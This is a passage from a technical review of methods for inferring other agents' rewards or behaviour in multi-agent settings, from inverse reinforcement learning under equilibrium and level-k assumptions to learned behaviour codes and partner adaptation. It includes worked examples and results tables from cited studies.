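The kernel density method gives a full posterior over b, while gradient ascent gives only one value. That value is about 0.85 after either 4 attacks in 5 rounds or 400 in 500, although the second record is much stronger evidence. After 5 attacks in 5 rounds, a higher b always fits better, so the search runs to whatever upper limit the designer has set. With the three-value prior, the posterior after these 5 rounds assigns probability 0.89 to b = 0.8 and 0.10 to b = 0.5, with a mean of 0.77.

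Both methods take little computation compared with solving the game again. For 500 observed steps and 10,000 triples, the kernel method needs 5 million comparisons between observation-action pairs, but only once, because they don't depend on B. Each new candidate needs new weights w_j and another weighted sum for every step. Gradient ascent on 1,000 steps for 500 iterations takes 500,000 passes through the policy network, which in Lee and Kwon's case has just two hidden layers of 64 units.

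The number of reward components matters more for the kernel method than for gradient ascent. Six weights with five possible values each give 15,625 combinations, so even 10,000 surrogates would often leave a candidate with no close neighbour. Gradient ascent has only one more coordinate to optimise for each added component, although the policy still has to learn to behave correctly across the larger range of weights.

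Mandyam and colleagues encountered this limit on a 5 × 5 grid world with a separate reward for each of the 25 squares. An agent following their average estimate would still head for the correct corner, but the estimated rewards of some other squares were wrong. On a 10 × 10 grid, they described the reward with two weights on the agent's coordinates instead of 100 separate numbers, and recovered the sign and relative size of both weights.

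They then tested their method on a simulator of sepsis treatment, compressing 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features. The training data came from four known rewards. They scored each inferred reward by how much true reward an agent loses by optimising it. With fewer than 1,000 observed samples, their method's loss was lower than or similar to that of AVRIL, a faster approximate Bayesian method, even when they gave AVRIL a prior based on the same known rewards. Recordings with known rewards are therefore most useful when the observer has seen little of the new agent.

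The kernel method also depends on the distance d_s. If an observation includes health on a scale of 0 to 100 and position on a scale of 0 to 1, Euclidean distance will mostly reflect differences in health. Actions such as "attack enemy 1" and "move north" have no natural distance between them. In STUN, o and a cover all the unknown agents together, so the number of quantities to compare grows with the number of those agents. Gradient ascent needs no distance between observations, because the policy network has learned which features matter for choosing an action. But it needs a policy whose output changes smoothly with c, whereas the kernel method can use recordings of any agents whose rewards are known.

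### Learning the estimate directly

A neural network can also learn to predict reward directly from behaviour. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train one network to compress a set of trajectories into a short code, and a second to predict the reward of any state from that code. As with surrogates, the training data consist of behaviour with known rewards. They also tested a variant that predicts the parameters of a reward function whose form is known, which is the same task as estimating B.

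They prove that, with enough data, this approach does as well on average as any method could, provided that the new behaviour comes from the same source as the training behaviour. In the running example, suppose a network trains on five-action records from equal numbers of surrogates at b = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If it minimises the squared error, it will learn to output 0.71 after four attacks and one guard, because the posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error.

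The network needs no hand-chosen distance, but it gives a single estimate rather than a posterior distribution. It also has the main weakness of surrogates, because the guarantee no longer holds if real agents turn their rewards into behaviour differently from the surrogates. Schwarzer and colleagues cite theoretical work on continuous actions in which even a tiny error in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred weights.

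### When steps depend on each other

Multiplying probabilities over steps treats each step as new evidence, but successive steps in a game often repeat much of the same information. Suppose the observer's log stores each of the teammate's five decisions three times, giving 12 attacks and 3 guards. The posterior for b = 0.8 rises from 0.71 to 0.95, although the observer has learned nothing new. Keeping one entry in three would correct this.

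The kernel method is especially prone to mistaking an agent's circumstances for its preferences, because p(o,a | B) includes the probability of being in a situation as well as of acting a certain way there. If surrogates with b = 0.8 spend 60% of their time near the enemy and surrogates with b = 0.2 spend 30%, each step near the enemy favours b = 0.8 by two to one. A teammate that spends ten steps there only because the match began there would produce odds of 1,024 to 1, whatever it did during those steps. Mandyam and colleagues' consistency proof doesn't cover this case because it relies on a theorem for independent samples.

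Lee and Kwon multiply only the probabilities of actions given observations. This is correct if the agent acts on its current observation alone, even though each situation depends on the previous one, because the agent's weights affect later situations only through its actions. The calculation becomes overconfident if the log repeats decisions, or if the agent commits to a plan and carries it out over many steps.

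### When the observer sees something different

Both methods assume the observer knows the other agent's observations. In practice, the observer has to reconstruct them from its own position and will make mistakes. Lee and Kwon tested the effect of such mistakes by adding random noise to the recorded observations, which range from −1 to 1.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Accuracy of the inferred character |
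|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | 98.3% |
| 0.1 | 91.8% |
| 0.2 | 81.1% |
| 0.3 | 69.5% |

The average reward in their driving task held up at an accuracy of about 90%, so the observer could tolerate noise of around 0.1.

Random noise is a fairly mild test because errors in different directions partly cancel out, while errors from systematic differences in what the two agents can see do not. Suppose a teammate with b = 0.8 sees the enemy in only half of the rounds and always guards in the rest. It attacks 38% of the time. An observer that assumes the teammate always sees the enemy will estimate b at 0.38 and mistake an aggressive teammate for a cautious one. More data will make the observer more certain of this estimate without correcting it.

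### Checking the posterior on StarCraft maps

Zhang and colleagues checked STUN's estimates against agents whose weights they knew, on two StarCraft maps. In one, 3s_vs_5z, three units of one type fight five of another. The other is corridor, a map that calls for more advanced strategies, according to the text, but MMM2 according to the caption in the published version. They present the results as heatmaps, where each row shows the posterior for one true value of the reward parameter. A perfect estimator would put all the probability on the diagonal. They conclude that the method infers the weights accurately on both maps, but they give no numerical error with the heatmaps.

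The running example shows how to read such a picture. The following table averages the observer's posteriors over many teammates, each watched for five rounds.

| True b | Probability on 0.2 | Probability on 0.5 | Probability on 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

The diagonal stands out, but the estimate for any one teammate is quite uncertain, especially in the middle row. A heatmap can show whether the estimator puts styles in the right order and which neighbouring styles it confuses. STUN's heatmaps cover a single axis from conservative to aggressive play, so they can't show whether the method could separate components with similar effects, such as a prey's rewards for avoiding predators and for saving energy. For the predator-prey rewards with up to six dimensions, Zhang and colleagues report the team's performance,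 which is only indirect evidence about the estimated weights.

A bright diagonal also doesn't rule out overconfidence. If the observer counted every decision three times, the rows would become sharper and the picture would look better. To detect the problem, researchers would have to check calibration, for instance whether weights that the posterior gives a 70% probability are correct about 70% of the time.

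## Estimating rewards by modelling how the agents reason about each other

An observer can also estimate rewards without surrogates. It assumes a rule for how agents choose their actions when they take each other into account, then searches for rewards that would lead agents following that rule to act as recorded. This is useful when nobody can train convincing surrogates, as with human drivers or mice.

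### Why single-agent methods mislead

Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with Chicken, a game in which two drivers approach the same crossing and each can swerve or go straight. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1. If both swerve, each gets 0. If both go straight, they crash and each gets −10.

In the recording, driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight. Fu and colleagues ran single-agent inverse reinforcement learning for each driver, using a reward that depended only on that driver's own action. For driver 1 they obtained 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, which suggests that it likes swerving. But driver 1 swerves only because it expects driver 2 to go straight. If it thinks driver 2 will go straight with probability q, swerving is worth −q and going straight is worth 1 − 11q, so it will go straight whenever q is below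 0.1. The learned reward wrongly predicts that it would still swerve against such a timid opponent.

Fu and colleagues prove that an observer can solve a separate single-agent problem for each player, holding the others' behaviour fixed, and obtain rewards under which the recorded play is an equilibrium. But rewards that explain the recorded play can work poorly when the other players change. In a simulated auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, the researchers learned one bidder's reward and then made the other three bidders value the item less. In the new auction, a bidder with the true reward earned 0.464 on average, while one with a reward learned by a general neural network earned 0.366. When the researchers built in the auction's payment rule and estimated only how much the bidder valued the item, the bidder earned 0.458. This estimate carried over because the payment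 rule already specified how the bidder's payoff depends on everyone's bids.

### The belief inside the rule

Even when the observer knows how payoffs depend on everyone's actions, it still needs to know what each agent expects the others to do. Most of the rules in this section fit one formula, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues set out in their work on MA-UITD:

P(a_i | s) ∝ exp(λ · Q̄_i(s,a_i)), where Q̄_i(s,a_i) = Σ μ_i(a_−i | s) · Q_i(s, a_i, a_−i)

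Here a_i is agent i's action, and a_−i denotes the other agents' actions. The sum runs over all possible values of a_−i, and agent i's belief μ_i gives the probability of each. The observer then looks for the reward weights that make the recorded actions most probable.

In the version of the running example where Attack does damage only if both players attack, a teammate that expects its partner to attack with probability q values Attack at bq and Guard at 1 − b. As before, an attack rate of one half fits b = 0.8 with q = 0.25 as well as b = 0.5 with q = 1, so the estimate of b depends on the rule used to set q.

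### Noisy equilibrium

The most common rule assumes that every agent's belief is correct. Each agent expects the others to act as they really do, and makes a Boltzmann-rational choice on that basis. A strict Nash equilibrium would be unsuitable, because it rules out suboptimal actions and a single slip in the recording would then exclude the true reward. If both players have b = 0.8 and λ = 2, the noisy equilibrium is the attack rate p that solves

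p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(0.8p − 0.2)))

which is about 66%.

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) applied a rule of this kind to large games. Its method, MA-AIRL, defines equilibrium through an imaginary process in which players take turns revising their actions. Each player makes a Boltzmann-rational choice given the others' current actions, until the frequency of each combination of actions settles. In the example, a player attacks 77% of the time if the other is attacking and 40% if the other is guarding. In the long run, both attack in 49% of rounds, both guard in 22%, and one attacks while the other guards in 29%.

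The probability of a whole joint action is hard to compute in a large game, so Yu, Song and Ermon maximise the probability of each agent's action given the others' actions. They do this with two networks per agent. A discriminator tries to tell recorded steps from steps that a learned policy has produced, and the policy trains to fool it. The discriminator has a fixed form:

D_i = exp(f_i) / (exp(f_i) + π_i(a_i | s)), where f_i = g_i(s,a_i) + γh_i(s′) − h_i(s)

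Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. When the policy succeeds, D_i is ½ everywhere. An unrestricted discriminator would then contain no usable reward, which was the weakness of an earlier imitation method. With the fixed form, D_i = ½ means exp(f_i) equals π_i, so f_i still shows which actions the agent favours. The term h_i accounts for the value of being in a good state, and g_i is the reward estimate.

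MA-AIRL has to keep retraining its policies and running them in the environment. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, avoid the contest between networks with a method called MAMQL. For each agent they learn the averaged value Q̄_i directly, with the other agents' current policies as the belief. Once those policies are fixed, the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and a known single-agent objective applies:

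minimise (1 − γ) · E[V_i(s₀)] − E_recorded[φ(R̄_i(s,a_i))]

V_i(s₀) is the value of the starting state. R̄_i, the reward implied by the value function, is Q̄_i minus the discounted value of the next state, and φ(x) = x − x²/4 discourages extreme rewards. Minimising the objective raises the implied reward of the agent's observed actions while holding down its expected total reward from the starting state. A separate network then learns a reward for each joint action, so that the average of these rewards over the other agents' behaviour matches R̄_i.

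The researchers tested MAMQL in three simulated environments. In Gems, two agents can work alone to collect gems worth 1 each, or work together to collect purple gems worth 6. The second environment was Overcooked, and the third was a road crossing where four vehicles earn 2 for arriving and lose 4 for a collision. The table gives average returns over 1,000 episodes.

| Method | Gems, per agent | Overcooked | Crossing |
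|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded experts | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| Same objective, values of joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |
| Behavioural cloning | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |

The third row is the most informative comparison because its method does not average over the other agents' actions. MAMQL also converged in 4,000 to 13,000 episodes, while MA-AIRL took 100,000. The squared error of its recovered rewards was 3 to 300 times smaller than that of the other methods. All the experts were simulated, and Haynam and colleagues warn that people may have biases that Boltzmann-rational choice doesn't capture.

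Averaging can also make different rewards look the same. If the partner attacks 66% of the time, a reward of 0.8 for attacking together and a reward of 0.53 for attacking whatever the partner does both average about 0.53. They lead to the same predictions with this partner but different ones with a partner that always attacks, much as in Chicken.

The equilibrium rule can also fail when a game has several equilibria, as in the earlier case of two players who could settle on either attacking or guarding. If the observer computes an equilibrium for each candidate reward, it may find one that the agents are not playing and reject the true b. Fu and colleagues note that MA-AIRL requires the game to have a single equilibrium.

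### Limited depth of reasoning

People often don't reason all the way to an equilibrium. Quantal level-k is an alternative rule that assigns each agent a depth of reasoning. A level-0 agent takes no account of how others might respond. A level-1 agent makes a noisy best response to level-0 agents, a level-2 agent responds to level-1 agents, and so on.

In the joint-attack game, suppose a level-0 player always guards, since that is the only action that earns a reward without help. The next table shows pairs of players who both have b = 0.8 and reason to the same depth. The last column gives the b that an observer would infer if it assumed a noisy equilibrium.

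| Depth | Attack rate each expects | Actual attack rate | b inferred under equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Level 2 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Level 3 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Equilibrium | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

An observer that wrongly assumes the agents are playing an equilibrium will mistake shallow reasoning for caution. This error is large when the agents reason at level 1 and small by level 3, so the observer's assumption about how they reason matters most when they reason only a step or so deep about each other.

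Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, estimate depth and reward together. They start with every depth equally likely and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each action. They then adjust the reward weights ω to increase

Σ_ξ Σ_k P(k | ξ, ω) · log P(ξ | ω, k)

where ξ is a recorded interaction and k lists the agents' depths. Each possible combination of depths therefore counts in proportion to how well it explains the recording.

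They applied the method to real traffic in which one car had to merge into an occupied lane, using 30 interactions for training and 15 for testing. The reward had components for progress, comfort and safety. One comparison method assumed that all drivers reason to depth 1. Another fixed in advance which driver was the leader and which was the follower. Since nobody knows the drivers' true weights, the researchers checked how well each method reproduced the test interactions.

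| Rule | Average distance from real trajectories | Correct decisions to yield or not |
|---|---|---|
| Depth inferred | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone at depth 1 | 17.38 | 73% |
| Leader and follower fixed in advance | 24.02 | 60% |

The test set is small, and if each interaction counts once, the gap between 93% and 73% is three merges. But the choice of rule also changed the conclusions about the drivers. With inferred depths, the merging driver balanced all three components, while the driver with right of way cared mainly about progress and comfort. Under the depth-1 rule, both drivers appeared to care mostly about safety and comfort. With fixed roles, the driver with right of way appeared to favour either safety or progress, depending on the random starting point.

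Tian and colleagues assume that a driver's reasoning depth stays constant during an interaction, although they noticed drivers who seemed to compete for an advantage at the start. Their method also has to solve the game at every depth for each new set of weights, on a grid of 250,000 states in the driving task.

### Beliefs that change during play

Teammates who have just met can't know each other's rewards, and their expectations change as they watch each other. Suppose a teammate with b = 0.8 at first expects its partner to attack 25% of the time, and later expects 77%. Its own attack rate will rise from 50% to 70%. An observer that assumes the teammate's expectation hasn't changed will think the teammate has become more aggressive.

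Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, reconstruct these changing beliefs before they estimate any reward. (Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict what others do by attributing goals and beliefs to them.) Their method, MIRL-ToM, works in two stages:

1. Take a short list of reward profiles that a teammate might plausibly have. Update the probability of each profile by Bayes' rule after every recorded action. This gives the belief that a partner could have held at each moment.
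2. For each agent separately, choose trial reward weights and simulate its play alongside a teammate that acts according to those beliefs. Adjust the weights until the simulated agent does each rewarded thing about as often as the real one.

The researchers tested the method on 16 recordings, of 25 steps each, from a simulated search and rescue task in which a Medic and an Explorer must be in the same place to evacuate a victim. In the hardest useful test, the list of profiles left out the teammate's true reward and contained only random behaviour, a focus on the task and a focus on helping. The method estimated the Explorer's weights as 0.43 for searching (the true weight was 0.25), 0.30 for evacuating (0.50) and 0.26 for going to a teammate who calls (0.25).

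The method estimated the Medic's weight on waiting at 0.26, but the true weight was 0.03. The Medic often waits because the Explorer has yet to arrive, so the method treated waiting as something the Medic valued in itself rather than as a means of evacuating victims. Better beliefs about the Explorer's reward wouldn't have fixed this, because the estimate was still 0.27 when the researchers supplied the true one. The estimated rewards reproduced the Medic's behaviour much more closely than its weights, with 2.66 evacuations per run compared with 2.94 under the true rewards.

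The estimates were worse when the agents' beliefs were badly wrong. When the researchers made each agent believe that its teammate's goals were the opposite of its teammate's true goals, the estimated weights did not converge within the 30 rounds of training. A milder error could be harder to notice, because the weights could converge to wrong values.

### Acting on a wrong belief about someone's goals

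In MIRL-ToM, the observer works out what an agent should have believed given the evidence, but the agent may have believed something else. *What Do Agents Think Others Would Do?* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) studies two drivers who deadlock during a lane change because each is mistaken about which lane the other wants. An observer who assumes that the drivers know each other's goals may conclude that both want to stay in their current lanes.

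Khan and colleagues infer an agent's goals together with its estimates of the others' goals, which they call level-2 inference. (This differs from level 2 in the quantal level-k rule.) Each agent computes an equilibrium for the game it believes it is playing, then carries out its own part of that equilibrium. The observer looks for the goals and beliefs that minimise the squared distance between the resulting trajectories and the observed ones. For two agents, it must estimate four sets of parameters instead of two, and for N agents, N² instead of N.

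The researchers simulated 64 lane changes in which both drivers wanted the same lane, and varied each driver's belief about the other's target from 0.5 to 4 metres across the road. Some changes went smoothly despite the mistaken beliefs, some involved abrupt swerves, and others happened late or not at all. For games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the researchers also derived a lower bound on the prediction error of an observer that ignores mistaken beliefs. The bound depends on how much the agents' views of the game differ.

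In the detailed example, both kinds of inference started with wrong estimates of the drivers' goals and corrected them once the lane change began. Only level-2 inference also showed why the drivers had been stuck. It recovered one driver's mistaken belief accurately and the other's roughly. An observer that ignores beliefs may therefore misjudge the drivers' goals mainly during the deadlock, when a third car would most need to know them.

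Khan and colleagues prove that estimating beliefs as well as goals is a non-convex problem even in simple games, so a gradient search can stop at a poor solution. Several combinations of goals and beliefs may also fit equally well, as with b and q in the running example.

### Inference from recordings alone

Zhang, Yang and colleagues designed MA-UITD for recordings of animals, where researchers usually have neither a simulator nor the chance to test a learned policy. They assume each agent expects the others to act as they did in similar situations. They also assume the reward depends on the state an agent reaches, through features Φ and weights w_i.

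The method learns successor features Ψ̄_i(s,a_i), which are the discounted totals of each feature that agent i can expect after an action, averaged over what the others might do. The action's value is then Ψ̄_i · w_i. Training alternates between two objectives:

- the recorded action should have a higher value than alternatives drawn at random
- the successor features at one step should equal the features of the next state plus the discounted successor features there.

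Both use only recorded steps, so the observer never has to model the environment or train a policy during inference.

On simulated tasks with discrete actions, MA-UITD came closest to the experts. In a version of Gems, agents trained on the rewards it inferred earned 2.95, compared with 3.58 for the experts, 2.59 for MAMQL and 0.52 for MA-AIRL. The ranking of the older methods varied by task, with MA-AIRL doing better than MAMQL when two agents had to cover two landmarks.

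With continuous actions, the correlation between recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.83 in the landmark task to 0.34 for the adversary in a pushing game. In Gems, the correlation was about 0.65 for both agents, yet the learned policy earned 3.98, more than the experts' 3.34. A policy can evidently earn high returns even when the recovered reward is only moderately accurate, so high returns are weak evidence that an observer has recovered the right reward.

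The researchers then applied the method to pairs of mice that had to go to the same zone to obtain a reward. In each pair, one mouse came to lead and the other to follow. The inferred reward for leaders depended mainly on their own position, while followers gained most from being close to their partner. The difference at short range was statistically significant (P = 0.026), but there were only five pairs. The researchers let the inferred reward depend only on the mice's positions and the distance between them, so a follower that uses its partner as a guide to the food could look like one that values company. The method also assumes that each mouse's expectations are accurate, an assumption that fails in Khan and colleagues' deadlock.

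### Fitting payoffs to language-model agents

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) fitted rewards to agents built on Google's Gemini Pro. In each round of one game, two agents choose quantities x₁ and x₂, and agent i earns x_i(15 − x₁ − x₂). Two selfish agents would each choose 5 and earn 25, but they would earn about 28 each if both chose 3.75.

The fitted payoff adds two terms to the agent's own earnings. One is the other agent's earnings, with weight θ, and the other is a penalty for choosing different quantities, with weight γ. Yao and colleagues assume that each agent picks the quantity that maximises this payoff in the current round. For agent 1 that gives

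15 − 2x₁ − x₂ − θx₂ − γ(x₁ − x₂) = 0

In round 2, agent 1 cut its quantity to 4 while agent 2 stayed at 5. With γ = 0, the equation gives θ = 0.4. By round 5, both had cut their quantities to 3.75, which gives θ = 1, as if each cared equally about both agents' earnings. Near the end of the game, θ fell to 0.6 in round 9 and to 0 in the final round.

These numbers describe the play well, but they are doubtful estimates of reward. The agents were prompted to maximise their own total over all rounds, and the published example of a cooperative prompt also included an explanation of why cooperation is beneficial. A selfish agent that expects others to return favours will cooperate early and stop at the end. Under a rule based only on the current round, this behaviour has to be interpreted as concern for the other agent that grows and then disappears.

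Each round also gives only one equation for two weights. In round 6 the researchers made the other agent raise its quantity to 5.625, and agent 1 responded with 5. They report θ = 0 and γ = 1, which they describe as retaliation, but θ = 0.1 and γ = 1.9 fit equally well. In round 7 the other agent dropped to 2.5 and agent 1 chose 3.75. The reported values, θ = 1 and γ = 0, don't satisfy the equation at these quantities. They do if agent 1 expected the other to choose 3.75, so the inferred reward again depends on the assumed belief.

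### Assumed rules compared with surrogates

Surrogates don't avoid this dependence. A surrogate learns what to expect from its training partners, and those expectations shape the behaviour that the observer later uses for comparison. In the joint-attack game, suppose surrogates with b = 0.8 train together until they reach the noisy equilibrium, where they attack 66% of the time. A real level-1 pair with b = 0.8 attacks only 40% of the time. Surrogates with b = 0.57 match that rate, so the observer will estimate b as 0.57 instead of 0.8, the same error it would make by assuming equilibrium.

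An explicit rule is easier to change than surrogates' expectations, which can't be changed without retraining. Tian and colleagues could try three rules on the same traffic recordings and compare their predictions. A good fit doesn't prove that the rule is right, because errors in the assumed beliefs and the estimated reward can cancel out. A more convincing test is whether the estimate predicts play with a new partner, as in Fu and colleagues' auction.

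Surrogates work better when time is short, because most of the work happens before the observer meets the unknown agent. The simulated tests of MA-UITD used between 500 and 4,000 recorded episodes, and MAMQL needed thousands of episodes of new play as well. Collecting that much data is practical for studying a species or a stretch of road, but much less so for a teammate the observer has just met.

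## Learned descriptions of behaviour in place of reward estimates

An observer that only has to respond well to another agent may not need to know its reward. In the running example, a teammate with b = 0.8 and λ = 2 and a teammate with b = 0.6 and λ = 6 both attack 77% of the time. The same response is best for both, so the observer doesn't need to tell them apart. Several methods therefore replace reward weights with a behaviour code, which summarises how the other agent behaves without explaining why. The code is a short list of numbers that a neural network learns to extract from past play.

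An early example is *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), which trained a network on the behaviour of simulated agents collecting objects in small grid worlds. The network predicted what the agents would do in new grid worlds without having to infer their rewards.

### Predicting the next interaction

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, designed a method called LILI for agents that meet repeatedly and change strategy between meetings. Each round of training has four steps:

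1. An encoder network reads the observer's record of the last interaction (its own states, actions and rewards) and outputs a code z of eight numbers, which stands for the strategy the other agent will use next.
2. The observer plays the next interaction with a policy π(a | s, z) that takes the code as an extra input.
3. A decoder network uses z to predict each next state and reward from the observer's state and action. Its errors serve to correct both networks.
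4. The policy learns to maximise the observer's total reward over many interactions, with later ones discounted.

The third step makes z represent the other agent's strategy. The observer has no labels for strategies, but it can predict its own rewards well only if z captures what the other agent is about to do.

Xie and colleagues tested this with two robot arms playing air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last ended up, and the blocker could not see where the striker was aiming. The blocker stopped 18% of shots when it moved at random and 91% when trained with LILI. When trained with the same learning algorithm but without a code, it settled on guarding one half of the table and stopped 44%. The striker followed a hand-written rule, so it had no reward weights to recover.

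LILI worked well when behaviour was noisy but less well when behaviour depended on a long history. In a simulated chase after a hidden target, its average reward was −0.72, compared with about −5 without a code. Adding random variation as large as the target's usual step lowered the reward to −1.72. When the target's movement depended on the last 11 interactions instead of the last one, the reward was −4.49, little better than without a code.

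### Influencing the other agent

The observer's actions affect the other agent's next strategy, so a policy that maximises long-run reward can learn to steer that strategy. When Xie and colleagues added a bonus for blocking shots on the left, LILI led the striker to aim left 41% of the time, compared with about a third for a version that optimised only for the current interaction. The striker never aimed in the same direction twice in a row, so no policy could achieve more than 50%.

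This steering policy was too brittle to play against people because it blocked with the edges of its paddle and failed when their shots were imperfect. The version without steering blocked 29 of 40 shots from one expert human, compared with 18 without a code.

Learning how a partner's strategy changes takes a lot of experience. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, therefore trained the observer to keep it from changing. They added a second term to its reward:

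R_total = (1 − β) · R_task − β · d(z_j, z_{j−1})

where d is the distance between the codes for two successive interactions and β sets how much stability counts. Small fluctuations in continuous codes made this reward noisy. The researchers got more consistent results with codes that are categories, where d is 1 if the category changes and 0 if it doesn't.

In a driving simulation, a slower car moved to the right lane if the observer had previously passed early on the left, and otherwise tried to cut the observer off. Only the agent with the stability reward learned to avoid every collision. In another task, a speaker kept its vocabulary fixed only if the listener made a detour to stand nearby. The LILI agent found the detour but gave it up because it reduced its reward in the short run.

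Stabilising works only if the observer can do something that keeps the partner's strategy fixed. The air hockey striker changed its aim after every shot, so no blocker could have stabilised it.

### Working from the observer's own view

LILI updates its code only between interactions, which is too slow for a partner the observer meets once. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, update it at every step with a method called LIAM. The encoder reads the observer's own observations and actions so far. During training, the decoder has to reconstruct what the other agent is seeing and doing, with the loss

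(reconstructed observation − true observation)² − log(probability given to the true action)

The researchers discard the decoder after training, so the observer needs the other agent's observations only while it is learning. By contrast, the surrogate-based estimators described earlier need those observations when they are applied to the unknown agent.

In one of the test games, each of two agents must go to the landmark of its own colour but can see only the other's colour. The observer sends messages, watches how its partner reacts and gradually works out its own colour. After ten steps, the decoder recovered both the observer's colour and the partner's actions from the code with more than 90% accuracy.

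Across three games, LIAM's returns were closer to those of an agent that always saw the other agents' observations and actions than to those of an agent that remembered only its own. Returns were lower than LIAM's when the code was trained to predict the observer's own next observations and rewards, much as LILI's is. However, Papoudakis and colleagues trained and tested with the same ten fixed policies per game, so their results concern familiar partners. They also note that LIAM learns only an average description if the other agent's actions don't affect what the observer sees.

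### Choosing among known strategies

A new partner's behaviour may fall outside anything the encoder has seen, and the resulting code can then be misleading. TALENTS, a method from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), avoids encoding new partners at all. It learns codes from recordings of many agents playing together, groups them into clusters, and trains the observer with artificial partners generated from each cluster. On meeting someone new, the observer keeps a weight w_c for each of the K clusters and plays the response that goes with the heaviest. After each of the partner's actions, it updates the weights:

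w_c ← (1 − α) · w_c p_c^η / Σ_k w_k p_k^η + α/K

Here p_c is the probability of the action under cluster c, η is a learning rate and α is a switching rate. With η = 1 and α = 0, the update is Bayes' rule. The last term keeps every weight from falling close to zero, which matters if the partner changes strategy.

Suppose there are two clusters, which attack 23% and 77% of the time, and a partner guards for 20 rounds before it starts to attack in every round. Under Bayes' rule, the aggressive cluster becomes the more probable one only after 21 attacks. With the switching term set to α = 0.05, this takes three attacks. The researchers saw the same effect when they swapped the partner halfway through a game: a version without the switching term failed to update and scored less in the second half.

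The rule is a no-regret method, meaning that its average prediction loss approaches that of the best sequence of clusters chosen in hindsight, provided that the sequence doesn't switch too often. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the method, concludes that with a truly novel partner the observer will do no worse than the best response to the closest known strategy. This claim is stronger than the bound supports, because the bound limits errors in predicting actions, not losses in the game. A cluster might predict most of a partner's moves and still lead the observer to respond poorly to the few that matter.

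The researchers tested TALENTS in a harder version of Overcooked, with 12 unfamiliar partners that had weighted event rewards like those in hidden-utility self-play. The table shows average scores when the training population also had such rewards. Like TALENTS, GAMMA generates artificial partners, but it does not cluster them. The last column shows scores for an agent trained directly with the population.

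| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Trained with the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

In Ring, the agent without explicit inference did almost as well as TALENTS. The same agent scored only 289 there when it practised with a fictitious co-play population, so better practice partners can provide much of the benefit of the clusters. In Forced Coordination, where each player has a fixed job, TALENTS did worse than this agent, probably because many of the generated partners were too unskilled for the team to earn much reward in training.

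In a study with 119 people, teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either alternative. Participants also rated TALENTS as more fluent and trustworthy than the agent trained with the population.

### Adapting from whole episodes

CooT, from Wang, Chuang and colleagues, gives a transformer, the type of network behind language models, the last five episodes in full instead of a compressed code. The researchers first trained a best responder for each training partner. Most of these partners had a hidden event-based reward. Each training example contains five past episodes played with one partner, a separately chosen game state, and the action that partner's best responder would take in that state. The network learns to predict that action. With a new partner, it starts with no episodes and adds each episode to its input when the episode ends, while its parameters stay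 fixed.

Wang, Chuang and colleagues tested it in five Overcooked kitchens alongside partners it had not trained with. The last column of the table compares each return with the return of the partner's own best responder.

| Method | Average return | Share of best responder's return |
|---|---|---|
| CooT | 68.8 | 57% |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 56.2 | 44% |
| Imitation of best responders, with memory | 52.9 | 42% |
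| Hidden-utility self-play with a behaviour code | 40.2 | 29% |
| The same, plus a guess at the partner's identity | 36.0 | 24% |

Adding a learned code made hidden-utility self-play worse, and searching over the encoder's settings didn't fix this. The researchers suggest that an encoder trained to reconstruct whole trajectories gives irrelevant details as much weight as those that matter for coordination. They built these two versions themselves and did not test LILI or LIAM, so the result is stronger evidence against this way of learning a code than against codes in general.

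CooT's advantage varied by kitchen. In Coordination Ring, it averaged a return of 38, below hidden-utility self-play's 41, although its return rose from about 30 in the first episode to an average of 41 over the first ten. In Counter Circuit, it averaged 23 over the first ten episodes, close to hidden-utility self-play's 21, but 28 over all 50, so most of its lead came after the tenth episode.

CooT needed one to six episodes to recover when the researchers swapped its partner in Coordination Ring. Keeping seven episodes instead of five lowered its return from 41 to 36, probably because the oldest episodes had become misleading.

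Thirty-six people also played in Coordination Ring with CooT and three other agents. Their average return with CooT was 63.5, compared with 53.0 for the next best agent, and half of them chose CooT as their favourite partner. They rated how well it adapted only slightly higher than the runner-up (3.1 against 2.9).

### Estimating reward by analogy

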